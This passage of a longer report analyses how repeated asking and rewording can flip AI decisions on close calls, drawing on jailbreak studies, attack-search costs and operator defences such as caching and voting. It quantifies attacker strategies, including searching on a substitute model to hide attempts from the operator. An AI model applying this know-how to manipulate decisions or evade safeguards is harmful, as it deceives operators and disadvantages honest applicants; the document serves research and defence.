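A seller's wording has to work on many shopping agents, but an applicant or litigant needs only one favourable decision and may be able to ask more than once. On a true close call, about five tries are usually enough if each try starts afresh and the attacker can keep the answer they like. Studies of requests that models normally refuse report hundreds or thousands of tries, but few of those requests are close calls.

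### The chance of at least one favourable answer

Let p be the choice rate for the option the attacker wants. One try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, N of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Choice rate | Average tries until the first success | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.2 | 5 |
| 20% | 5 | 14 |
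| 5% | 20 | 59 |
| 2% | 50 | 149 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

If a model picks the attacker's option with a small probability p, the attacker needs about 3/p tries for a 95% chance of getting it at least once. Resampling alone is enough for a true close call, and 14 tries are usually enough even when the model picks the other option four times in five.

Many decisions that look unstable are harder to flip than that. On a split appeal where one answer in 20 differed from the rest, the losing side would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of a flip, if the true rate of the rarer answer was 5%. Among Choi's five contested legal questions, the same chance would take at least 165 rewordings on the steadiest question, but ten would be enough on either of the two most evenly divided.

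An attacker who doesn't know the choice rate soon gets a rough idea of it. After ten failures in a row, the rate is probably below about 26%, which is a good reason to change the wording or give up.

The formula assumes that p stays the same and that no try affects another. Arguing with the model in the same conversation breaks this assumption, because the model's earlier answer becomes part of its input. If an operator stores the first decision and returns it every time the attacker asks, the attacker gets only one try.

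### Estimating the chance from stored answers

Researchers don't need a separate experiment for every number of tries. They can ask M times, store the answers and count the k favourable ones. The chance that N answers picked at random from the store include at least one favourable answer is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

Here C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N answers from M, and C(M − k, N) is the number of ways to choose N unfavourable ones. With 9 favourable answers out of 20, the estimate for five tries is 97%. Putting the observed rate of 45% into the first formula instead gives 95%. That shortcut is too low on average, because underestimating p raises the estimated chance of failure by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

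The stored answers can't show what would happen beyond M tries. They also reveal little about rare outcomes. If none of 20 answers is favourable, the estimate is zero for any number of tries up to 20, although the true choice rate could still be as high as 14%.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, warn that the estimate describes an attacker's chances only if the draws are different attempts. They found that part of their own experiment had sent identical text to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so its hundred draws were one attempt repeated. They raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment. They recommend routinely counting how many of the responses to each request are distinct. In their main repeated runs, the typical share of distinct responses was 97% to 100%.

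*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a similar check, which counts distinct responses to confirm that repeated answers come from new runs of the model. This works less well for close calls. If the model answers only A or B, even a thousand independent answers contain at most two distinct texts. Researchers would need to compare the reasoning that precedes the answers, or confirm directly that the system isn't reusing old answers.

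### Why an average over many cases misleads

Suppose a test contains 100 decisions. On 50 of them, the model picks the option the attacker wants half the time, and on the other 50 it does so once in a thousand answers. The average choice rate is 25%, and at that rate the formula predicts success on 94% of the decisions after ten tries. The true figure is about 50%, because the attacker will have succeeded on nearly all of the first 50 decisions and hardly any of the others.

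The close calls flipped within the first ten tries. The success rate rises from 50% at ten tries to about 82% at a thousand, but almost all of that increase comes from the hard cases.

An average over attempts can be just as misleading. Zhang and colleagues tested two defences for a small Gemma model, with 100 tries at each of 100 harmful requests. One defence stopped 99.8% of attempts, so about 20 got through, spread over 12 requests. The other stopped only 95.6%, so about 440 got through, but on only 10 requests. The researchers point out that safety reports usually give the average over attempts, whereas a persistent attacker gets the best result from all of them.

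### The power law and the dispute over it

Best-of-N became well known through work on *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues tested 159 harmful requests, altering each at random up to 10,000 times. At least one version succeeded for 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude, 100 versions were enough for 41%. A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

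The success rate S, averaged over the requests, roughly followed a power law in the number of tries:

−ln S = aN^(−b)

The two figures for Claude imply a b of about 0.28, so a tenfold increase in tries roughly halves −ln S. Hughes and colleagues could predict the success rate at 10,000 tries from the first 1,000 on text requests, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

A power law is surprising here, because the chance that N tries at a single request all fail should shrink exponentially, as (1 − p)^N, where p is the choice rate. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* for individual jailbreak requests and mathematics problems. The power law appears only in the average across cases, and only if the density of cases with a choice rate near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), so that some harder cases always remain.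 Llama 3 8B didn't follow the power law, because every request succeeded within the permitted tries, leaving no very hard ones.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) later fitted the mix of cases directly in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assumed that the choice rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that the attack has not yet succeeded on after N tries then falls in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many of the requests are very hard. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that an attack that does worse on the first try can overtake another with more tries, in one case by the fifteenth.

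Feng and colleagues stress that their fitted values would change with a different set of requests. An exponent measured on refused requests therefore can't be used to predict how quickly loan decisions or split appeals would flip.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) found that, as attempts increase, the share of requests for which every attempt has failed falls as a power law under a weak attack and exponentially under a strong one. The exponential fall makes sense if a strong attack leaves few very hard cases.

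In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Biroli disputed that there is a clean power law. He gave five open models up to 10,000 altered versions of each harmful request. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. In his model, very hard requests become rare faster than any power law allows. He used results from up to 100 versions to predict the share of requests that would still fail after 10,000, and his predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. Predictions from the Beta distribution were off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on another.

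Biroli also has a simpler explanation for the exponential fall at large N. Once the attacker has succeeded on every request in the test set except the hardest, the curve follows that one request, whose chance of resisting every attempt falls exponentially. As expected under this explanation, the exponential fall began at a larger N in his data when the test set was larger.

His evidence comes only from models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, he altered the numbers that represent the text inside the model. An outsider can't do this, but a smaller test with altered text gave results of the same form. He also used another model to judge which answers were harmful, and a human check of 500 answers found that only 14% of those it flagged were harmful. The exponent still drifted with a stricter judge, which was correct in 79% of the cases it flagged.

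The dispute matters little for a single close call. It is about how many very hard cases a collection contains, and both sides accept that an attacker's chance of still having failed on a single case falls exponentially with the number of independent tries.

### Is it better to reword or to ask again?

Biroli's other contribution is to separate two budgets that earlier work had combined, the number of rewordings and the number of answers to each. If an attacker tries N rewordings of one case and asks each one m times, the chance of at least one success is

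1 − (E[(1 − p)^m])^N

Here p varies from one rewording to another, and E is the average over all rewordings.

Suppose half of all rewordings succeed 90% of the time and the other half never do. An attacker with four tries could spend them in different ways:

| How the attacker uses four tries | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One rewording, four times | 50% |
| Two rewordings, twice each | 74% |
| Four rewordings, once each | 91% |

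The average choice rate is 45% in every row. The difference arises because a failure is evidence against the wording. Before the first try, a rewording has a 50% chance of being useless. After one failure, that chance rises to 91%, so a new rewording is much more likely to work than another try at the old one.

This holds in general because (1 − p)^m is a *convex* function of p, meaning that its graph curves upward. The average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, so E[(1 − p)^m] is never smaller than (1 − E[p])^m. Repeating one rewording is therefore at least as likely to fail as spreading the same number of tries over fresh ones. The two strategies are equally good only if all the rewordings work equally well.

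An attacker may not need to reword a close call. If the original text has a choice rate of 45%, there is also a 91% chance that at least one of four identical requests succeeds. Rewording could even lower the odds. If the new versions succeed only 30% of the time on average, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 76%.

Rewording helps most when a model gives nearly the same answer every time to one wording but a different answer to another, as the models in Huang's study of yes–no questions often did. This also happens at temperature 0, where each wording succeeds almost always or almost never. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, repeating unchanged requests 500 times at temperature 0 raised the success rate very little. With altered requests, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the text models' final success rates by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points. At temperature 1,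 altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unchanged ones after 500 tries, depending on the model.

The advice can reverse when extra answers take little compute. A model has to process each new rewording, but it can then generate several answers to it without processing it again. If processing a rewording takes r times as much compute as generating an answer, then N rewordings with m answers each take N(r + m) times the compute of one answer. For a small Qwen model on which tries succeeded about 5% of the time on average, Biroli calculates that the best number of answers per rewording is about four when r is 1 and about nine when r is 4. At that success rate, a single failure is weak evidence about whether the wording is any good.

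In the example where half the rewordings work 90% of the time, a rewording that fails once very likely belongs to the other half. Trying it again is worthwhile only if a new rewording costs more than about six times as much as an answer. A litigant who pays a fee for every filing saves nothing by repeating the same text, so rewording each time is better. Someone who pays mainly for the model to read a long case file might do better requesting several answers to each version.

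A wording that succeeds once in a best-of-N search may not work reliably again. Hughes and colleagues reused successful text versions at temperature 1 and found that they worked only about 30% of the time. This doesn't matter to an attacker who needs one success, but finding a reusable input takes more work.

### What counts as a success?

Best-of-N studies usually count a goal as reached if any attempt at it works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that the usual term, "attack success rate", hides this, because the figure is a share of goals, not attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time. A method that makes 392 attempts can therefore look far better than one that makes a single attempt, even if its individual attempts are no more effective.

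The result also depends on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (October 2026) sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B 100 times each. When any answer without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, all 50 requests succeeded at least once. The share fell to 80% with a trained classifier, 50% with a stricter judge that also assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing, and about 42% in an informal reading by one of the researchers. Some answers that passed the refusal-phrase check were incoherent text containing words from the request.

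Asking many times magnifies the effect of a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed answers as successes, then after 100 tries about 63% of requests will seem to have succeeded even if none did. Still, the model seems to have complied with some of the requests. When it answered each request only once, none succeeded under any of the three automated checks, and the stricter judge and the human reader largely agreed about which requests succeeded after repeated tries.

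The number of tries can also change which attack looks better. In the same study, one method led another by 32 points, then trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed how many answers each could produce and how one of them searched. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the numbers of tries before the test and reporting the results for all of them, so that nobody can pick the most flattering result.

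Successes are easier to count for close calls, because an answer of A or B needs no judge. Counting is harder when the model writes freely and another model has to sort its answers, as happened with some of the Reddit posts. One approval and nineteen rejections count as a success in a best-of-N study, but the approval helps an applicant only if the bank acts on it and disregards the rejections.

### Why refusals exaggerate the cost

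Models usually respond consistently to a harmful request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 such requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each at various temperatures, and sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. On Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of the requests got the same label every time. The most common label made up 40% to 60% of the answers for only 7.9% of the requests.

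Most of those were requests for copyrighted text, where the models may have been unsure whether complying would do any harm. Models complied with copyright requests 45.9% of the time on average. If they complied with every such request at that rate, at least one of five tries would succeed about 95% of the time. Some requests probably succeed more often than others, but the average shows that refusals can include close calls when the rule is unclear. Models' answers to requests about self-harm were almost perfectly consistent.

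Even very rare harmful answers can appear if an attacker asks enough times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small models 313 unchanged harmful requests 10,000 times each. An automated judge found at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of the requests on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.6% when the model gave a single answer with randomness switched off. On Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would by itself make 63% of the requests look successful, so the 74.0% figure for Llama could be well above the true one. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge wasn't making mistakes at that rate on every model.

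Angell and colleagues measured such rare answers with fewer requests by sampling from a version of the model that they had altered to be less safe. They weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it than the altered one. This let them estimate chances of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. A close call doesn't require this method, because 20 ordinary answers are enough to show that both options are common.

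They also found that ordinary rewrites of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A push of 2.3 in log-odds is enough to multiply the rate of a very rare outcome by ten, so this effect may not be much bigger than those seen on close calls.

Rewording therefore saves far more tries on a refusal than on a close call. A push of 2 is strong, though some single sentences produced larger ones in moral dilemmas. On a refusal with a choice rate of 0.1%, a push of 2 raises the rate to about 0.7% and cuts the tries needed for a 95% chance of success from 2,995 to 407. On a close call with a rate of 45%, it raises the rate to 86% and cuts the tries from five to two. Jailbreak research concentrates on changing the input because repetition alone is so slow on refusals.

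In another respect, the research on refusals makes flipping a decision look easier than it is, because it assumes that an attacker can make thousands of private attempts. An applicant may have to pay a fee or wait months before trying again. For close calls, the limit is often the number of chances, not the odds on each one. At a 45% choice rate, an applicant has a 45% chance of approval if allowed one application and an 83% chance if allowed three.

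## What does it cost to find a wording that works reliably?

When a model is equally likely to choose either option, getting one favourable answer takes two tries on average. Confirming that a wording reliably raises the choice rate from 50% to 65% takes hundreds of answers, and finding such a wording probably takes more than a thousand. At late-2026 prices, that comes to about $1 on a cheap model and $83 on Claude Fable 5.2, one of the more expensive ones. These are estimates, because no study appears to have measured the cost for close calls. The nearest measurements are for decisions the model was confident about.

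Many attackers have no use for such a wording because they can just try again. Raising the choice rate from 50% to 65% cuts the average number of tries from 2 to 1.54. If a real try takes no more effort than a test, a search that uses 1,500 answers saves effort overall only after about 3,200 decisions. A better wording is more useful when real attempts are expensive or scarce. With the same increase in choice rate, an applicant who pays $50 per application saves $23 on average, and a seller whose listing reaches 1,000 shopping agents that each decide only once gains about 150 sales.

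### How many answers a test needs

To check whether a new wording raises the choice rate from p to p′, a researcher needs roughly this many answers to each wording:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] / (p′ − p)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's *power*) of detecting a real difference. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the general form of this formula.

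| Choice rate with the new wording (50% with the old) | Push, in log-odds | Answers per wording |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | 1,600 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 390 |
| 65% | 0.6 | 170 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 40 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 20 |

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) planned 138 trials to detect a difference close to that between 50% and 65%. That number is consistent with a one-sided test, which looks for a change in only one direction. An attacker could also use a one-sided test, but it wouldn't distinguish a wording that backfires from one that has no effect. If the original wording's choice rate is already known precisely, testing a new wording takes only about 85 answers, so one long run of the original can serve as the baseline for many candidates.

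Close calls also take the fewest answers to test a wording on. If the original choice rate were 5% instead of 50%, the same push would raise it only to about 9%, and confirming that increase would take about 660 answers per wording.

The formula assumes independent answers. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, warns that repeated queries to one model carry less information than the same number of independent queries would. This matters most to a seller, whose wording has to work on many pages. If answers about the same page have a correlation of 0.2, ten answers on each of 17 pages, or 170 in total, give the seller only as much information about the average choice rate as 61 independent answers would.

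### How a search fools the searcher

Suppose an attacker tries 20 rewordings eight times each, and none of them has any effect on an even call. Any one of them has a 3.5% chance of succeeding at least seven times. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.035)²⁰ ≈ 51%

On average, the best of the 20 succeeds 6.5 times out of eight, an apparent choice rate of 82%. With fresh answers, the rate falls to about 50%, because the luck that made it the winner doesn't repeat. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from choosing a prompt and scoring it on the same data, even though the model itself doesn't learn from that data.

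When some wordings really are better than others, the winner keeps part of its lead. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding to estimate how much. In its simplest form, the share that survives is

s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the spread of the wordings' true choice rates and e is the typical sampling error. If the true rates vary by about 10 points around 50%, eight tries per wording give an error of about 17 points, and only a quarter of a wording's observed lead over the average would be expected to remain with more testing. A wording that succeeded seven times out of eight (88%) would then have a true rate of about 59%. With 170 tries per wording, 88% of the lead would be expected to remain.

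Hu and Tang measured the effect by having small Qwen models rewrite their own task instructions and keep any rewrite that scored better. With 16 test questions, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 unused questions. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They measured accuracy across many questions rather than repeated answers to one close call, but selection inflates both in the same way.

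Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Keeping a rewrite only if it also won on a separate half of the questions didn't lead to better instructions over whole runs.

Testing on a small sample can also lead someone to choose the wrong prompt. In an example with eight prompts, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) calculates that someone who compares average scores on 20 items will miss the best prompt 43% of the time, though the one they choose may be only slightly worse.

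### Dropping weak candidates early

Giving all 20 rewordings 170 tries each would take 3,400 answers, most of them spent on useless wordings. A cheaper plan is to test every candidate briefly, drop the weakest and spend the remaining answers on the others. Suppose that one of the 20 raises the choice rate to 65% and the rest do nothing:

| Plan | Answers | Chance that the good wording survives the first cut |
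|---|---|---|
| 170 tries for all 20 | 3,400 | No cut |
| 20 tries each, then 150 more for the best ten | 1,900 | 91% |
| 20 tries each, then 150 more for the best five | 1,150 | 73% |

Discarding more wordings in the first round means collecting fewer answers, but it more often loses a wording with a modest effect. A wording that raised the rate to 80% would rank in the best five about 98% of the time, so early cuts suit an attacker looking for large effects.

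Developers use the same idea to improve prompts. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) tried a version that drops the lower-scoring half of the prompts at each stage. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (2024) found that early increases in budget greatly improved the chance of finding a good prompt, while later increases added little. It recommends starting with a small budget and stopping when extra queries no longer help.

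The winning wording still needs a fresh test, with 170 new answers to it and 170 to the original. Including that test, the smallest plan in the table takes 1,490 answers in total.

### Measured searches

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) searched for short additions that would reverse correct, confident decisions by Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text. On emails, 11 of 28 searches succeeded, after a median of 1,287 queries. A full search of 2,000 queries took about two minutes and cost about $0.10. Including failed searches, each success took roughly 4,400 queries and cost roughly $0.22.

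On nine other collections of documents, 58 of 180 searches succeeded. In 50 of those 58 cases, the addition also worked on at least six of ten fresh queries, which means that few of the successes were luck.

Liu and colleagues also looked for additions that would each work on many documents. Finding one took up to 50,000 queries, or about $2.50 at the price they paid for emails. These additions reversed 43% of decisions on documents not used in the search, while a neutral note reversed none. On documents from another collection, with a different question, they reversed 18% on average. The rate varied widely, and one addition reversed at least 90% of decisions in five other collections.

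It is hard to say whether finding a reliable wording for a close call on a text-writing model would take more or fewer requests than it did on Jev. It might take fewer, because Jev gave its answers high probabilities, and moving a probability from 99% to 50% takes a push of about 4.6 in log-odds, far more than a close call needs. But it might take more, because Jev reports a probability every time, and those probabilities varied by only 3 or 4 points across identical requests. Two readings per wording could therefore reveal a 15-point change that takes 170 answers to detect when each answer is only A or B.

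Other searches used more queries. The searches for *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on Jev, took 381,284 queries for eleven methods and 633,022 for a twelfth. At the price Liu and colleagues paid, these roughly one million queries would cost about $50, excluding the cost of the language model that proposed many of the changes. *OptAgent* (2025) improves the search terms that shoppers type, using simulated shoppers to judge the results. Each round takes 1,525 model calls because every simulated shopper scores about 60 products. Improving one shopping search costs about $8.

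### What a search on a close call would cost

Prices for text-writing models vary widely. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10, and Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40. OpenAI lists the same rates as Haiku's for GPT-6 Luna in its enterprise plans. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same as Sonnet and GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as Fable.

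The estimates below assume that the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each answer, most of them reasoning.

| Price per million tokens, read / written | Two tries | One comparison (340 answers) | Staged search (1,490 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 / $0.50 | Under 1 cent | $0.24 | $1 |
| $2 / $10 | 3 cents | $5 | $21 |
| $8 / $40 | 11 cents | $19 | $83 |

If the model answers in one word without reasoning, the cost falls by about 70%. Anthropic also charges half price for requests that can wait. Longer cases cost more. Reading a 100,000-token file 1,490 times at $8 per million tokens would cost about $1,200 before any discount.

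The least certain assumption is that one of the 20 rewordings works. Nobody seems to have measured what share of rewordings moves a close call by 15 points. If only one in a hundred did, an attacker would need five or six batches of 20 on average, and the search would cost five or six times as much.

An attacker may be able to skip the search by using a cue that studies have already shown to work. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small OpenAI models picked a tool about 43 percentage points more often when its description included several phrases of praise. If a model initially picked the tool half the time, an attacker could confirm an effect that large with fewer than 20 answers per wording.

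### Practising on another model

The attacker can instead search on an openly available model and try only the best candidates on the target; one reason to do this is cost. *Inducing Overthink* (2026), a study of inputs that make models reason at needless length, moved its search to the open model Qwen3-14B because hundreds of queries to a commercial model would often cost too much. For one of its methods, *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* also used a small Llama model as a stand-in.

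If a candidate that works on the substitute has probability t of working on the target, the attacker must try about 1/t candidates on the target. Suppose each gets 170 tries there, and the attacker also needs 170 answers to the original wording:

| Transfer probability t | Candidates tried on the target | Answers needed from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 380 |
| 50% | 2 | 510 |
| 20% | 5 | 1,020 |
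| 10% | 10 | 1,870 |

Searching directly on the target takes 1,490 answers, so a substitute reduces the number of target queries only if t is above about 13%.

Using the substitute saves money only at a higher t, because searches on it also cost money. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of OpenRouter's catalogue, puts the median price of closed models at 5.6 times that of open ones. At that ratio, and with a separate search for every candidate, the substitute is cheaper only if t is above about 31%. If the substitute cost one-eightieth as much as the target, a t of 14% would be enough.

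An average t can make the plan look better than it is. If t is 50% for half of all targets and 2% for the other half, the average of 26% suggests that the attacker needs about four candidates. In fact, the attacker would need about two for the first kind of target and about 50 for the second. Candidates from the same search may also fail for the same reason, so after several failures the attacker has good reason to try a different substitute.

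Practising on another model also hides the search from the target model's operator. The operator might notice 1,490 versions of one loan application, but can't see the answers an attacker collects from another model. An attacker who skips the test on the target submits only one application, which looks like any other.

The drawback of that secrecy is that the attacker no longer knows whether the wording works. If the wording has a 30% chance of raising the approval rate from 50% to 65% and otherwise does nothing, the applicant's overall chance of approval is 54.5%. Submitting the original application twice would give a 75% chance of at least one approval.

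### The same bill for an honest auditor

An auditor measuring how easily a model tips has to pay for the same answers. Buecheler and colleagues asked for 24 choices for each product pair at each price, or 1,152 trials per cue on each model, and ran 113,472 trials in their full audit. If each trial took about 300 tokens, the whole audit would cost around $70 on a model priced at $2 per million input tokens. The insider-trading study collected 300 answers to each of 37 wordings, or 11,100 per model.

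Even large samples can miss modest effects. Allouah and colleagues ran 200 trials per product category before trying a rewritten description. If they also ran 200 afterwards, they had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 11 percentage points for a product that started with one eighth of the sales. The average gains were only 3 to 6 points, so some of the rewrites without a significant effect may have worked.

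Decisions that change less often on repetition can take fewer cases to audit. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) calculates that, when 5% of verdicts change on repetition, it takes about 185 cases to detect a flip rate 5 points higher and 477 to detect one 3 points higher.

An attacker can stop at the first wording that works, but an auditor who finds none hasn't shown that the model is safe. If an auditor tests 20 random rewordings and none works, up to 14% of similar rewordings might still work, even if the tests never miss a real effect. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 rewordings with no successes.

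## What can an operator do against repeated asking and rewording?

The operator of an AI decision system can make simple repetition nearly useless by deciding each case once and reusing that decision. Rewording is harder to stop because the system has to recognise an old case in new words. Most measures do little against an attacker who has practised on another model and submits a wording that works the first time.

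### Giving identical requests identical answers

An attacker would gain nothing by asking again if identical requests always got identical answers. Setting the temperature to 0 makes answers more consistent, but they can still vary. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), researchers sent each prompt ten times at that setting, and the answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports different outputs about a quarter of the time for GPT-4o mini and less than a tenth for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures count any change in the text, so the decisions themselves probably varied less.

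Close calls are the most exposed to this variation. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026) ran four open models 50 times on the same questions while changing the other requests the hardware processed alongside them. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely moved, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 moved noticeably. The models' raw scores fluctuated by similar amounts at every probability level, but the same change in a score moves a probability most when that probability is near 0.5. At temperature 0, a one-word decision flips only if the fluctuation puts the other option ahead. When a model reasons before answering, it generates many more words at which this can happen.

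Operators who run their own models can remove this variation with software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the other requests. SGLang, a program for running language models, has a mode that does this, but operators have to turn it on. According to *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), the published speed tests of that mode were run with a time-saving cache switched off, so they don't show the full slowdown.

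Even if a model always gives the same answer to the same text, rewording can still work, because a new wording can get a different answer. This consistency can also shorten an attacker's search. Confirming that a wording works can normally take hundreds of answers, but if answers never vary, one favourable answer is enough to show that the exact text will work again, at least on the same model with the same instructions.

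Zhang and colleagues, who studied best-of-N attacks, recommend running safety checks as a separate deterministic step, because a check that the model performs while answering is resampled on every try.

### Taking a majority vote

An operator can also ask the model 15 times and choose the option that gets at least eight answers. If a single answer favours the attacker with probability p, the vote does so with probability

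Σ C(15, k) pᵏ(1 − p)^(15 − k), for k from 8 to 15

When p, the chance that a single answer favours the attacker, is 10%, a majority vote of 15 answers favours the attacker about 3 times in 100,000. When p is 45%, the vote still favours the attacker about 35% of the time, and an attacker who sends five fresh requests, each with its own vote, gets at least one favourable decision about 88% of the time. Without voting the figure would be 95%, so the operator gains little from using 15 times as many answers. Reducing a 45% chance to 5% would take roughly 270 answers per decision.

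Voting also magnifies the effect of a tipping input, because it averages out random variation between answers but not the effect of the wording. An input that shifts the log-odds by 0.6 raises the attacker's chance of getting the answer they want from 45% to 60% on a single ask, but from 35% to 79% in the vote.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) measured how much of AI judges' disagreement between differently worded prompts came from chance and how much came from the wording. With one judging method, most of it was chance, and doubling the number of calls per verdict cut the disagreement from 18.3% to 11.0%. With another, most of it came from the wording, and extra calls made almost no difference.

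A majority vote also doesn't correct mistakes that the model makes consistently. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), taking the majority of three runs improved AI agents' accuracy on multi-step tasks by at most two percentage points, because an early wrong step tended to lead to the same wrong answer.

### Deciding once and remembering

If the operator stores the first decision and returns it whenever the same case comes back, an applicant with a 45% chance keeps that chance however often they ask. The difficulty is recognising the case after someone has reworded it.

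Many AI services already use software that attempts this, mainly to save money. A *semantic cache* converts each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If a new request is close enough to an old one, the cache returns the old answer without calling the model. *MemBoost* (2026) calls the two possible errors false misses and false hits. In a false miss, the cache treats a reworded case as new, and the attacker gets another chance at a different answer. In a false hit, it matches a new case to an old one, so someone receives a decision about somebody else's application.

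A stricter similarity threshold reduces false hits but causes more false misses. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested this on collections of search queries, chat prompts and classification tasks. Raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 cut the share of search queries answered from memory from 23.2% to 8.6%. Even at 0.99, the rate of wrong answers exceeded the permitted rate in five of 15 tests, reaching up to 5.2 times the limit.

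Their own system stayed within the limit in all 15 tests. It adjusts what it reuses by checking stored answers against new ones from the model. That check would be misleading on close calls. If the model picks one side 45% of the time, a stored decision will differ from a new one about half the time, even when the cache has matched the case correctly. The system would treat these differences as bad matches and stop reusing the decision, which is what the attacker wants.

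Standard forms also cause problems for text matching. In *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025), requests shared a template and differed in details such as the product, and every match that a conventional semantic cache made was wrong. Two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's income would look just as similar. A second model could check each match, but *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) points out that this adds a model call and a delay to many requests. This would be a minor drawback for a mortgage lender, though it is a serious one for a chatbot.

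A lender or court can often avoid the problem by matching requests by applicant, property or case number instead of by text, so a rewording never looks like a new case. This works only where identities are reliable, which rules out most anonymous chat services.

### When should new facts reopen a decision?

An operator that reuses a remembered decision has to reconsider it when the facts change, and text similarity is a poor guide to whether they have. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that an added condition can change the correct answer while barely changing the embedding. With a similarity threshold loose enough to catch rewordings, the operator may therefore reuse the old decision even when an applicant has a new job.

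A better method is to store the facts behind each decision and compare them with the facts in the new request. The operator then reopens the case for a corrected income or a newly discovered document, but not for a new tone or paragraph order. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a simpler version, which discarded stored answers when notified of a change. It returned almost no outdated answers, but it worked only when someone repeated a question exactly.

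An attacker can respond by adding facts that are true and new but unimportant. If each new fact reopens the case for a fresh decision, an attacker who adds two gets three decisions instead of one. The operator can require documents and reopen cases only for facts that bear on published criteria.

The operator could also fix the randomness instead of the decision, by assigning each case one random number between 0 and 1 and approving the case whenever the model's choice rate is above that number. A fact that raises the rate from 45% to 60% would then change the outcome in 15% of cases, and a fact that doesn't affect the rate would change nothing. But this requires a precise estimate of the choice rate, which can take hundreds of answers.

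Remembering earlier answers also preserves bad decisions. *Many Steps into One* reports that 62% to 92% of the answers one cache reused were wrong, because the model had usually been wrong the first time. An honest applicant who was unlucky on a close call gets no second chance unless the operator allows appeals.

Sharing a memory between users creates another risk, because the first person to ask may settle the answer for everyone. An attacker can plant a false answer that later users receive. Zhang, Yao and colleagues propose a defence that blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of planted answers but also rejected 5% of legitimate matches. Keeping a separate memory for each case or user would avoid most of this risk.

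Even when the memory works perfectly, the first decision depends on the first text submitted. An attacker who knows this will test versions of it on another model beforehand.

### Restating the case in neutral form

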